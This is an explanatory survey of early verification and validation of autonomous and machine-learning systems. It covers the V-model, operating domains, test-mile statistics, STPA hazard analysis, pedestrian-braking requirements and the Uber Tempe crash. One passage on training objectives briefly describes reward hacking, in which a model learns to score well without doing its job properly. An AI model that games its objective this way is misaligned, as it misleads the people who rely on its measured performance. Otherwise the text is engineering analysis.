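# Early Verification and Validation of AI and Autonomous Systems

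## What verification and validation mean for a system that learns

Engineers verify and validate a system before they rely on it. Verification compares the system, or a part of it, with its specification. Validation compares both the system and the specification with what people need where the system will be used. These checks are routine for ordinary machines and software. They are harder for autonomous systems, such as cars, aircraft, robots and weapons that sense, decide and act without continuous human control, because many of these systems contain parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Early verification and validation means starting both checks while engineers are still settling the concept, requirements, data and design, before there is a complete system to test.

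In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished validation from verification with two questions, which appear in the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and the question for verification is "am I building the product right?" The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines validation as assessing "a planned or delivered system" against the operational need. Because this definition includes planned systems, validation can begin when only a plan exists.

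Suppose a city orders a delivery robot, and the specification requires its camera software to find 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set of 10,000. The developer's model finds 9,920 and passes. Of the 80 people it missed, 60 were among the 300 in the test set who carried umbrellas. The model therefore finds 80 per cent of people with umbrellas and 99.8 per cent of everyone else. On a wet day, when half the people on the pavement carry umbrellas, its detection rate drops to about 90 per cent. Verification succeeded, because the measurements were correct and the model met the specification. The mistake was in the specification, which required only an average over a test set with few umbrellas, and only validation could have caught it.

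Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, use umbrellas as an example of a situation that data may underrepresent. They also point out that some errors are more serious than others. A plain accuracy score counts all errors equally, but a car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign will probably just annoy the driver behind, while one that mistakes it for a 30 mph sign may drive straight into traffic.

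In machine learning, "validation data" means data that engineers hold apart from the training examples and use during training to compare versions of a model and tune its settings. A good score on this data is not validation in Boehm's sense. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a draft aviation standard that keeps to the engineering meaning. Under that standard, validation checks that the requirements for the learned part are correct, complete and suitable, and verification checks the datasets and the trained model against those requirements.

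### The V-model and the tracing of requirements

Engineers often draw development as a letter V. The left arm goes down from the concept and system requirements, through the architecture, to the design of individual components. Programmers write the code at the bottom. The right arm goes back up through tests of components, assembled subsystems and the whole system, and ends with acceptance by the users. Each level on the left matches the level at the same height on the right, so component tests check the component designs, system tests check the system requirements, and acceptance checks the original need. Anyone who writes a requirement should therefore be able to name the test that will show whether the system meets it.

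*Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by the NASA researcher Alwyn Goodloe, describes how civil aviation defines correct behaviour for ordinary software. Engineers start with functional requirements and safety analyses, which identify hazards and the ways parts can fail, and refine them into a precise specification. A formal specification has a starting condition ψ and a required result φ. A program S is correct if, whenever it starts with ψ true, it finishes with φ true. Goodloe calls a specification "actionable" when engineers can refine requirements this far. Such a specification also defines wrong behaviour, because any final state in which φ is false is an error.

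Engineers keep a trace that links each requirement to the design and code that implement it, and each piece of code to the tests that exercise it. They can follow the trace in both directions to find functions that are missing from the code or that no requirement calls for.

Coverage measures show whether the tests have run all of the code. For the most critical airborne software, the DO-178C guidelines require modified condition/decision coverage. For example, a warning might sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet *and* the landing gear is up. The tests must make the warning both sound and stay silent, make each condition both true and false, and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough, one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. If a branch still has not run after all the tests written from the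 requirements, either a test is missing or the branch does something that no requirement covers.

### Where training data breaks the chain

A learned component is a system component whose behaviour comes from training on data. Usually, engineers choose the structure of a neural network and supply labelled examples, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs closely match the labels. In Goodloe's phrase, "the data is the algorithm", since the examples replace the specification and program logic of conventional software.

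The chain then fails at its first step because often nobody can write the specification. Goodloe gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of birds, and asks what could specify a hummingbird other than many gigabytes of bird pictures. Without a specification, the tester has no general rule for deciding whether an output is right, only the labels on the examples in the test set.

It also fails in the middle, because a requirement to detect pedestrians at 40 metres corresponds to no particular weight or group of weights. At the bottom, coverage is not a useful measure, because a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage of a neural network, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, while a typical network carries out much the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows, so one picture exercises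 all of it. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed branches. Goodloe considers that target easy to reach and not very meaningful, and *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) cites later research that found it insufficient.

Engineers cannot test every possible input. Ellis and colleagues calculate that a colour camera with only 256 × 256 pixels can produce 16,777,216 to the power of 65,536 different images, a number with more than 470,000 digits. The model that engineers test may also differ slightly from the one that flies, because they train it on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small onboard computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this conversion can introduce subtle discrepancies.

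Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, a learned component still gives the same output for the same input, and Ellis and colleagues treat it as deterministic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore separates "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and plans to approve learned AI first. European aviation regulators have added a second V, for data and training, to the usual V-shaped development process. They call the checks along the resulting W learning assurance.

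How much of the chain breaks depends on what the component is for. Goodloe's example of a good case is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance conventionally, so they can state what a network doing the same job must do, though they still cannot trace that statement to individual weights. An autopilot that must stay inside a fixed boundary is similar, since a simple program can check its position at any moment. Goodloe sensibly advises concentrating on functions of this kind. However, this excludes the pedestrian detector, and Goodloe accepts that machine learning is most attractive for perception because no conventional method works well there.

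### The operating domain

Even when engineers cannot specify exactly what a component must do, they can specify the conditions in which it must do it. The operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions (places, weather, traffic, speeds, tasks) in which a system is designed to work. Whether the delivery robot's 99.2 per cent is adequate depends on this domain. The figure may be adequate if the domain excludes rain and the robot stays indoors on wet days, but if the domain includes rain, the test set was a poor sample of it.

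Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed autonomous systems are reliable only inside such a boundary, with closed factories and warehouses as the clearest successes. They think the restriction is often a deliberate and proper engineering choice, but evidence from inside the boundary does not show that a system would be reliable on an open street.

The learned component also needs its own domain, described in different terms. The city describes the robot's domain by streets, hours and weather, while the camera model's domain is described by brightness, blur and the height of a person in pixels. Someone has to work out which pixel heights and light levels the streets and hours imply, and then collect data to match. Part of the tracing problem has therefore moved from the code to the description of the world. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in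 Aviation* (Werner, 2026) identifies defining these two domains, and tracing between them, as a key remaining challenge under the European aviation framework.

### Autonomy without learning, and learning without autonomy

Autonomy and machine learning often appear in the same system, but an autonomous system may contain no machine learning. The Department of Defense treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, which carries it out without external control. AI is a means of doing so, and machine learning is one kind of AI. In the guidebook's example, a driverless ground vehicle might use a trained model to interpret camera video and hand-written rules to choose its route.

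Farrell and colleagues mark machine learning as "not central" in eight of the 11 case studies they discuss. Their workshop grew out of two research communities, formal methods and agent programming, in which explicit decision logic is common, so the proportion is a poor guide to how common such systems are on the roads. One of the eight is a mine-inspection drone that must retrace its path and land safely if it loses its signal. Collins Aerospace, by contrast, has built a small neural network that learned from data but controls nothing. It recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot, who is free to ignore them. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as a deliberately low-risk trial.

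Autonomy and learning cause different problems. An autonomous system has no operator who might catch an error, so responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. When a system learns its behavior, engineers have no written rules to inspect. They can trace the mine drone's rules from requirement to code, however unpredictable the mine. Nobody can do that for the altitude network's weights, but a pilot can review its advice before acting on it. The delivery robot has both problems because it learns and operates autonomously.

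The Department of Defense evaluates an AI component mainly by measures of performance, such as accuracy, and an autonomous system mainly by measures of effectiveness, meaning whether the whole machine accomplishes its mission. The machine can fail its mission even if the component performs well.

### What counts as early

Defence programmes divide testing by purpose. Engineers use developmental testing to find problems while they can still fix them. In operational testing, users try the finished system in realistic conditions. Developmental testing is mainly verification and operational testing is mainly validation, though each involves some of both. Traditionally, operational testing followed developmental testing as a separate stage. The Department of Defense now wants testing to be a continuum that extends "left" into early development and "right" into the years after fielding.

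Early assurance, or "shift left", is the part of that work that comes before a complete system exists. For the delivery robot it would run roughly as follows:

- **Concept:** decide where the robot will work, and whether that includes rain.
- **Requirements:** ask whether 99 per cent on average is the right figure, and whether anyone can test it.
- **Data:** count the umbrellas.
- **Architecture:** provide a simpler device that can stop the robot when the detector fails.
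- **Training:** look at how the errors spread across conditions, as well as at their total.
- **First simulations:** run the trained model through virtual streets.

The usual reason to verify and validate early is that a bad requirement costs less to correct on paper than after the system is built. Later tests are still needed because, according to the Department of Defense, an AI component can be fully validated only inside the complete system, under realistic conditions.

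Ellis and colleagues have placed the main assurance techniques on the V-model, in what they call a preliminary attempt.

| Phase | Stage of the V-model | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Design and development; integration | AI safety methods, learning from human feedback, uncertainty estimation, training that weighs errors by their cost, formal methods |
| Acquisition | Test and evaluation | Standards, software testing, automated search for failing test cases, machine-learning metrics |
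| Sustainment | Transition, operation and maintenance | Runtime monitoring, resilience engineering |

They also sort techniques by the size of the thing tested. Methods that need access to a component's model or source code suit single components, while methods that use only inputs and outputs often suit the whole system better. This mapping requires a system with separable parts and leaves aside designs in which one network turns camera images directly into steering. Results from any of these techniques can serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

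The table has two limits for early assurance. It starts at design and lists no techniques for checking the concept or the requirements, which is where the robot's specification went wrong. It also lists each technique under the phase in which it is used, which can be much later than when engineers must plan for it. For example, a runtime monitor operates in service, but engineers have to allow for it when they design the architecture.

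Farrell and colleagues put more emphasis on the early stages of development. In their June 2026 roadmap, which grew out of a workshop held two years earlier, they spread the work of making a system reliable from the first requirements to changes after deployment, and reject treating reliability as "a late-stage verification activity". The open problems they list include realistic models of unpredictable environments, the gap between simulation and hardware, and ways to turn a result about one neural network into a guarantee about the system that contains it. They also ask how to combine proofs, simulations and physical tests into one convincing argument.

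Their timetable puts shared terminology, benchmark case studies and templates for evidence within the next ten years, languages for stating what each component assumes and guarantees in ten to twenty years, and broad regulatory acceptance more than twenty years away. Narrow acceptance has come sooner. The FAA has already agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that the altitude network complies.

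## Why the work is placed at the start of design

Engineers and regulators give three main reasons for starting verification and validation early. Tests of a finished system cannot show that very rare failures are rare enough. Choices about sensors, data and objectives limit the evidence that anyone can collect later. Repairs are also said to cost more the later they are made. The limit on final testing is the strongest reason because it follows from arithmetic, though it applies only to rare failures. The claim about repair costs is the oldest and has the weakest support.

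### What a final test can show

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and no trial affects the next. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below *p* needs a run of passes so long that a system failing at rate *p* would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

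When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*n* ≈ ln(20) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

If the delivery robot is allowed to fail on at most one trip in 1,000, it has to complete about 3,000 test trips without a failure, or about 3 million if the limit is one trip in a million.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to cars, with each mile as a trial. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so *n* is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Claims about less severe events need far fewer miles because those events are more frequent, but more ambitious claims need far more.

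| What the test must show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent better than the human rate (with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

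The 275 million miles are a minimum, and many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail the test. A car with half the human death rate would have only about a 22 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles under the formula for imperfect tests.

Researchers can settle questions about common events with road data. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

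A company can reach RAND's distance once its cars are in service. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. But this evidence arrived after the decision to put the cars on the road. Waymo treats the crash record as a check after the fact and relies on a safety case to decide whether each software release is safe enough.

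The formula also holds only if the system stays the same throughout the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only when they all come from the same software version. Waymo's miles come from more than one version. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports a warning from Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, that Waymo constantly changes its software and vehicles, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

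A system can perform well on average and still be weak in one kind of place. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo's favourable comparison with human drivers would not have revealed the problem, because the human benchmark excludes freeways.

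Testing every possible situation is as infeasible as testing every possible camera image. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), which set research goals for testing autonomous systems, lists "state-space explosion" as its first challenge, meaning that the number of situations grows exponentially as conditions and their interactions multiply. If ten features of a street can each take four values, there are about a million combinations. With 20 features there are about 1.1 trillion, and testing one per second would take almost 35,000 years. The total is even higher when people react to the machine or when its decisions depend on earlier events.

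This growth in the number of situations rules out exhaustive testing, but it does not lengthen the statistical test. The formula contains only *p*, however many situations exist, provided that the trials sample them as often as they will occur in service. Developers can meet that condition for a car by driving it on ordinary streets, but they cannot test a weapon in a future war, so military systems face both difficulties.

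The Department of Defense also asserts in the 2015 strategy that the difficulty of testing is "inversely proportional to the amount of early design time V&V performed". Taken literally, this means that doubling the early work would halve the difficulty of the later tests. The department offers no data for this and no unit for measuring either quantity. Early work plausibly makes later testing easier, but there is no reason to believe that the relationship is inversely proportional. The strategy recommends doing most testing before anyone assembles the complete system, so that the final tests confirm existing evidence.

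### Early choices limit later evidence

The arithmetic shows that a final test is not enough without other evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, show that strong evidence from before the road test can reduce the mileage required. This does not establish when engineers must collect that evidence. In principle, they could run all their proofs and simulations in the last month before release.

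Some of the evidence will be available only if someone has planned for it. Statistical methods that get more evidence from each mile, for example by sampling dangerous scenarios more often, typically need detailed operating data, validated simulators or fully specified prior beliefs, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). If a car does not record the relevant details as it drives, they cannot be recovered later.

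The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) develops this argument for military systems. The main reason it gives for involving testers early is to avoid discovering problems in "relatively mature, difficult-to-modify designs". Testers lack the resources to cover every operating condition, so they should identify which performance the mission depends on and which parts of that performance are new and undemonstrated. They can then test those parts while the design is still easy to change.

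Engineers may overlook the contract, which is also an early choice. Its terms determine whether the government can inspect the training data, and therefore how far anyone can verify and validate that data. If a supplier regards its synthetic data as intellectual property and withholds it, testers have to compensate with longer and more expensive tests. For example, if the supplier of the city robot's detector kept its training images private, the city could not count the umbrellas in them and would have to discover the problem by testing in the rain.

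Designers also need to plan for instruments early. The Department of Defense points out that testers can extend a result to new conditions only if they know that the system made the right decision for the right reasons. If a robot stops in front of a pedestrian, for example, a record of the detector's output would show whether it recognised a person or reacted to a shadow. The recorder adds weight and uses space and power, so designers have to allow for it when they allocate these. Without it, even a thousand correct stops would give testers little evidence about how the robot would behave in other conditions.

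The training objective matters too, because improving a model's average can make its worst behaviour worse. Suppose a new version of the robot's detector missed ten fewer people without umbrellas but six more with them. It would find four more people in total, so an objective based on the total would favour it. The guidebook also warns of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the job properly. It compares this to an office that pays workers by the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms. Correcting the objective means retraining the model, so any earlier tests will have been run on a version that won't be used.

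Some of these choices are harder to reverse than others. A team can collect more pictures of rainy conditions late in a project, at extra cost. Moving a camera on several hundred finished robots is harder, and so is obtaining data rights from a supplier that has already won the contract.

The guidebook's own example only partly supports placing the work at the start of design. It describes two failures of self-driving cars from the company Cruise: one car hit an articulated bus, and another dragged a pedestrian, who suffered life-threatening injuries. The guidebook attributes the failures partly to design, because the cars relied on neural networks that could not predict what would happen when a pedestrian stepped in front of another vehicle. But it also attributes them to missing state standards, insufficient testing and outdated lane maps, which the company could have updated at any time.

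Another objection applies specifically to early testing of learned components: developers change models quickly, which the Department of Defense acknowledges makes it hard to generalise from any one test. A detector's score in the first month may be a poor guide to the performance of the version that ships a year later. Early work stays useful for longer when it secures access to data, a place for instruments and an objective that reflects the mission. The guidebook gives reasons to expect fewer late discoveries from such work, but does not quantify the reduction.

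### The disputed cost of late repairs

The argument that errors cost more to fix later goes back to Boehm, who described the effect in 1976 and plotted it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. In his data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, the cost of fixing an error rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. The curve for small projects was flatter. Boehm and Victor Basili later put the cost ratio at about 100 for problems found after delivery, but about 5 for small, non-critical systems, according to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023).

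The usual explanation is that one sentence in a requirements document can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of manuals. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind this explanation in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or related work, and they found only nine sources with real project data. One was a 2004 report on NASA projects, which supported its own curve with a table of nine earlier studies. Of the nine studies in that table, only Boehm's book used real project data, and several others were invented examples or pen-and-paper exercises.

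They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a management method in which developers log their working time by the minute and record where each error arose and where they removed it. For errors from each phase of development, the researchers compared the repair times at successive later phases. Repair time included finding the error, preparing a fix and checking it. The median times, in minutes, were:

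| Where the error arose | Review in the same phase | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Late repairs often took somewhat longer, but almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The exception was errors from the planning phase, which took 24 minutes to fix in unit testing and 8 minutes in a requirements review. Menzies and colleagues concluded that delay does not lengthen repairs as a general rule, though it may still do so in some kinds of project.

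The result is much stronger evidence against a hundredfold increase than against a twofold or threefold one. Repair times varied so widely that the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a real one. For requirements errors found in system testing, the middle half of repair times spanned 108 minutes, and the slowest tenth of repairs took at least 126 minutes, compared with at least 42 minutes for errors found at the first review.

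The choice of teams matters even more. The teams reviewed and inspected their work at every stage, and removed 44 per cent of their errors before coding. They were already doing early verification, which may be what kept their late repairs cheap. The study had no comparison group without these habits. Two of its authors disclosed that they worked for the institute that developed the method.

Newer data suggest that delay increases repair time modestly. Jones (2021), in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, plotted 7,000 errors from one safety-critical software project and found that repair time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and finding it. An error found four phases later would take about twice as long to fix as one found in the next phase. Jones adds that early detection also takes effort, because people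 who will not read a requirements document may be willing to try working software, and some coding mistakes appear only when teams combine their parts.

Early checks can be worthwhile even if repair times stay flat, because they leave fewer errors to find. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes 14 projects in an organisation that ran an automatic code checker before system testing. After all tests, 1.2 errors per thousand lines remained, compared with what appears to be a model's estimate of 1.9 without the tool.

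### Hardware, certification and retraining

The 171 projects are a poor guide to robots and aircraft. They had a median length of 61 days and a median team size of six. Only two were embedded systems (software built into a device), although 19 were in aviation and 15 in medical devices. The data stop before delivery and count only working time, so they leave out recalls, new parts and repeated certification. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may still hold for the basic architecture of a system such as an aircraft carrier, and say they have no evidence either way for high-assurance software.

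For a system with learned parts, changing the system may be the easiest step in a late repair. Suppose the city discovers the umbrella problem after its robot has completed 2,900 of the 3,000 failure-free trips. The developer adds rainy pictures and retrains the detector, perhaps in a few days. Retraining changes the weights, so under the rule that test evidence must come from the same version, the count returns to zero. If the developer had counted the umbrellas before training, it would have needed the same pictures but lost no trips. In this example, the harm from delay depends on the length of the final test, so it is greatest for systems that must meet the strictest failure rates, which require the longest tests.

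Developers can relax this rule by arguing that a small change leaves some of the old evidence valid, and they can repeat simulations automatically. They can also send new software to a fleet cheaply over the internet, but this can't fix a hardware problem such as a badly placed camera.

Nobody in this dispute offers a curve showing how the cost of fixing an error rises during the development of such systems. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* expects the cost to rise most when an error has become part of the architecture, contracts or deployed data, but presents this as a judgement. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) argues that early checks on data labelling should be cheaper because late ones force teams to discard finished work. Despite its title, the paper does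 not test this claim, but proposes an experiment that would run the same checks at three points in the labelling process and compare the results.

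## Setting requirements and finding hazards before training

Checking the training data for signs of rain, such as umbrellas, helps only if someone has already decided that rain matters. Engineers make such decisions in a fixed order. They describe how people will use the system, define its operating domain, identify hazards, write safety requirements for the whole system, and then derive requirements for the learned component. An omission in an early step carries through to all later steps.

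Pedestrian emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when it is about to hit someone, is simple enough to follow through the whole process. In 2024, the US road safety regulator issued a standard requiring it on new light vehicles by September 2029. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that litigation and a regulatory freeze have left carmakers unsure whether and when the rule will take effect. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published each step of the process for SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes a simulated car.

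### From the concept of use to a safety requirement

SMIRK is designed to assist a driver on country roads. The driver stays in charge, and the system can only brake. Its operating domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daytime weather, at no more than 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

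The team held a workshop to identify hazards and found two. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. A missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the team rated it as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. These ratings depend on how people use the system. In a driverless car with the same detector, nobody could brake after a miss, so that hazard would need a new rating.

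One safety requirement addresses both hazards: the system must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missed pedestrians, and the "only if" rules out ghost braking.

### System-theoretic process analysis

A workshop can miss hazards that nobody in the room thinks of. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to search for hazards, and engineers can begin it when they have only a concept. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts it with older methods, in which engineers work out how each part might fail and then combine the probabilities. Those methods can overlook accidents in which no part fails. For example, the landing legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not cover it. The software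 treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

STPA treats safety as a control problem. The SMIRK team did not use it, but the four steps of STPA would apply to the same function as follows.

Analysts first list the losses to avoid, such as death or injury. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For example, one hazard is that the car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. A pedestrian stepping out doesn't count as a hazard because the designers cannot control it, and a camera failure is only one possible cause of the hazard. Analysts then reverse the hazard to get a constraint, which here is that the car must keep enough distance to stop.

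The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The driver and an automatic controller can both command the brakes, and the radar, camera and speed sensor send information back. Each controller has a process model, its current picture of what it controls. The automatic controller's model might be that a person is crossing 60 metres ahead.

Next, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways, and each example leads to a more specific constraint.

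| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the brake command | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The controller does not brake for a person in the car's path | Brake whenever a collision with a person is imminent |
| It is present when it should not be | The controller brakes hard for a shadow while a lorry follows closely | Do not brake hard without a real obstacle |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller brakes when the car can no longer stop in time | Start braking while there is still room to stop |
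| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The controller releases the brakes because the detector loses the person in one image | Keep braking until the car stops or the path is clear |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that could produce each unsafe command. For example, the detector might miss the person, which would make the process model wrong. They also look for cases where the controller gives the right command but the car does not carry it out, perhaps because the road is icy.

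Analysts cannot remove an unsafe command from the list just because a safeguard exists. A missing brake command stays on the list even if the driver is supposed to brake, since the driver may be looking elsewhere.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at lower cost. However, they are judging their own method, and they cite workshop presentations as evidence. STPA also produces no probabilities or distances. It can show that braking too late is dangerous, but engineers need physics to calculate when braking must begin.

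### How braking distance sets the detection range

Suppose a car travels at speed *v*, its computers and brakes take time *t* to react, and it then slows at a constant rate *a*. To stop in time, it must recognise a stationary person at a distance of at least

*R* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, a car that reacts in half a second travels 9.7 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 27 metres, so the detector needs a range of about 37 metres. If a slippery road limits braking to 4 m/s², the required range rises to 57 metres.

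Borg and colleagues express the requirement as a time. The detector must recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away, a threshold they took from an earlier system and checked against braking distances. With the same half-second reaction time, the distances compare as follows:

| Speed | Stopping distance with good grip | Stopping distance on a slippery road | Distance covered in four seconds |
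|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 31 m | 56 m |
| 70 km/h | 37 m | 57 m | 78 m |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 110 m | 111 m |

With good grip, the four-second rule leaves a margin of at least 35 metres at all three speeds. On a slippery road, the margin falls from 25 metres at 50 km/h to about one metre at 100 km/h. This is because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance covered in four seconds grows only in proportion to speed. Raising the speed limit in the operating domain therefore requires checking whether the detector's range is long enough.

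The main requirement on SMIRK's detector is now specific enough for testers to check. The detector must miss no more than 7 per cent of upright pedestrians within 50 metres when the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away. This applies on a single-lane rural road in clear daytime weather, at up to 70 km/h. Other requirements set 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, a limit on false detections, and a speed of at least ten images per second.

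The team also limits how often misses may cluster. In 99 per cent of runs of five consecutive images, the detector must miss a pedestrian no more than once. This is stricter than the 7 per cent limit, because a detector that missed 7 per cent of images at random would miss at least two out of five in about 4 per cent of runs, and would fail. Five misses in a row would last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost ten metres.

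Engineers can calculate the distances from physics, but not the percentages. The team took the 93 per cent from an example in safety guidance by the University of York, then checked that SMIRK could achieve it. This shows that the target is realistic, but not that it is safe enough. To derive a percentage from a safety goal, engineers would need to know how often emergencies happen. If a fleet had 1,000 emergencies a year and its owner could accept ten in which the car failed to brake, the system could fail in 1 per cent of them. Engineers would then have to convert that figure into an error rate per image, and that conversion depends on how misses cluster.

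### Using tools to check requirements

The Department of Defense warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. Engineers can find some of these faults by writing requirements in a structured or formal language, with fixed patterns that a computer can interpret. Consider three simplified rules for emergency braking:

1. If the detector reports a person and a collision is less than four seconds away, brake.
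2. If the image is unlike the training data, do not brake.
3. If no collision is less than four seconds away, do not brake.

Three yes-or-no facts determine which rules apply: whether the detector reports a person, whether a collision is close, and whether the image is unfamiliar. A tool can check all eight combinations. It would find a contradiction when the detector reports a person, a collision is close and the image is unfamiliar, because rule 1 requires braking and rule 2 forbids it. It would also find a gap, because no rule applies when a collision is close and the image is familiar but the detector reports no person. Anyone could find these two faults by hand, but as engineers add facts, the combinations soon become too numerous to check that way.

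SpeAR, a requirements language from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, works with patterns of this kind. One example concerns a water tank, whose pump must run and whose valve must stay closed as long as the low-level sensor is off. In SpeAR this becomes:

`while (low_sensor == #OFF) :: always (pump_state == #ON and valve_state == #CLOSED)`

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) reports that researchers applied the patterns to 90 per cent of the requirements for AutoGCAS, which steers a fighter aircraft away from the ground when a crash is imminent. The language can therefore express most of the requirements of a real safety system. The laboratory does not say how many contradictions or gaps it found, so the result does not show how many errors the method catches.

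Engineers can also combine such languages with STPA. In a doctoral thesis, Abdulkhaleq developed an algorithm that translates unsafe scenarios into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time. Engineers can then verify software against these statements and generate tests from the same analysis.

Human reviewers are still needed when tools are used. When the SMIRK team inspected its requirements document, reviewers found two missing requirements, that the detector recognise pedestrians regardless of their size and regardless of their appearance. A tool could have found these gaps only if someone had already defined size and appearance as variables. Tests need review too. US regulators had to correct an error in their test for a pedestrian hidden from view, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems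 for Light Vehicles* (2024).

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driving system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

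The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 107 metres, which was early enough to stop. Under the braking limits Uber had set, the car needed roughly 41 metres to stop from 44 mph. A requirement on detection range alone would not have saved her, because the software failed to predict that she would cross.

The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane.

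The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to withhold hard braking for one second, because of concerns about false alarms, and relied on the operator to act. The operator received no alert when that second began. When it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. An STPA would have had to list both the missing and the late brake command as unsafe, even with an operator in the car.

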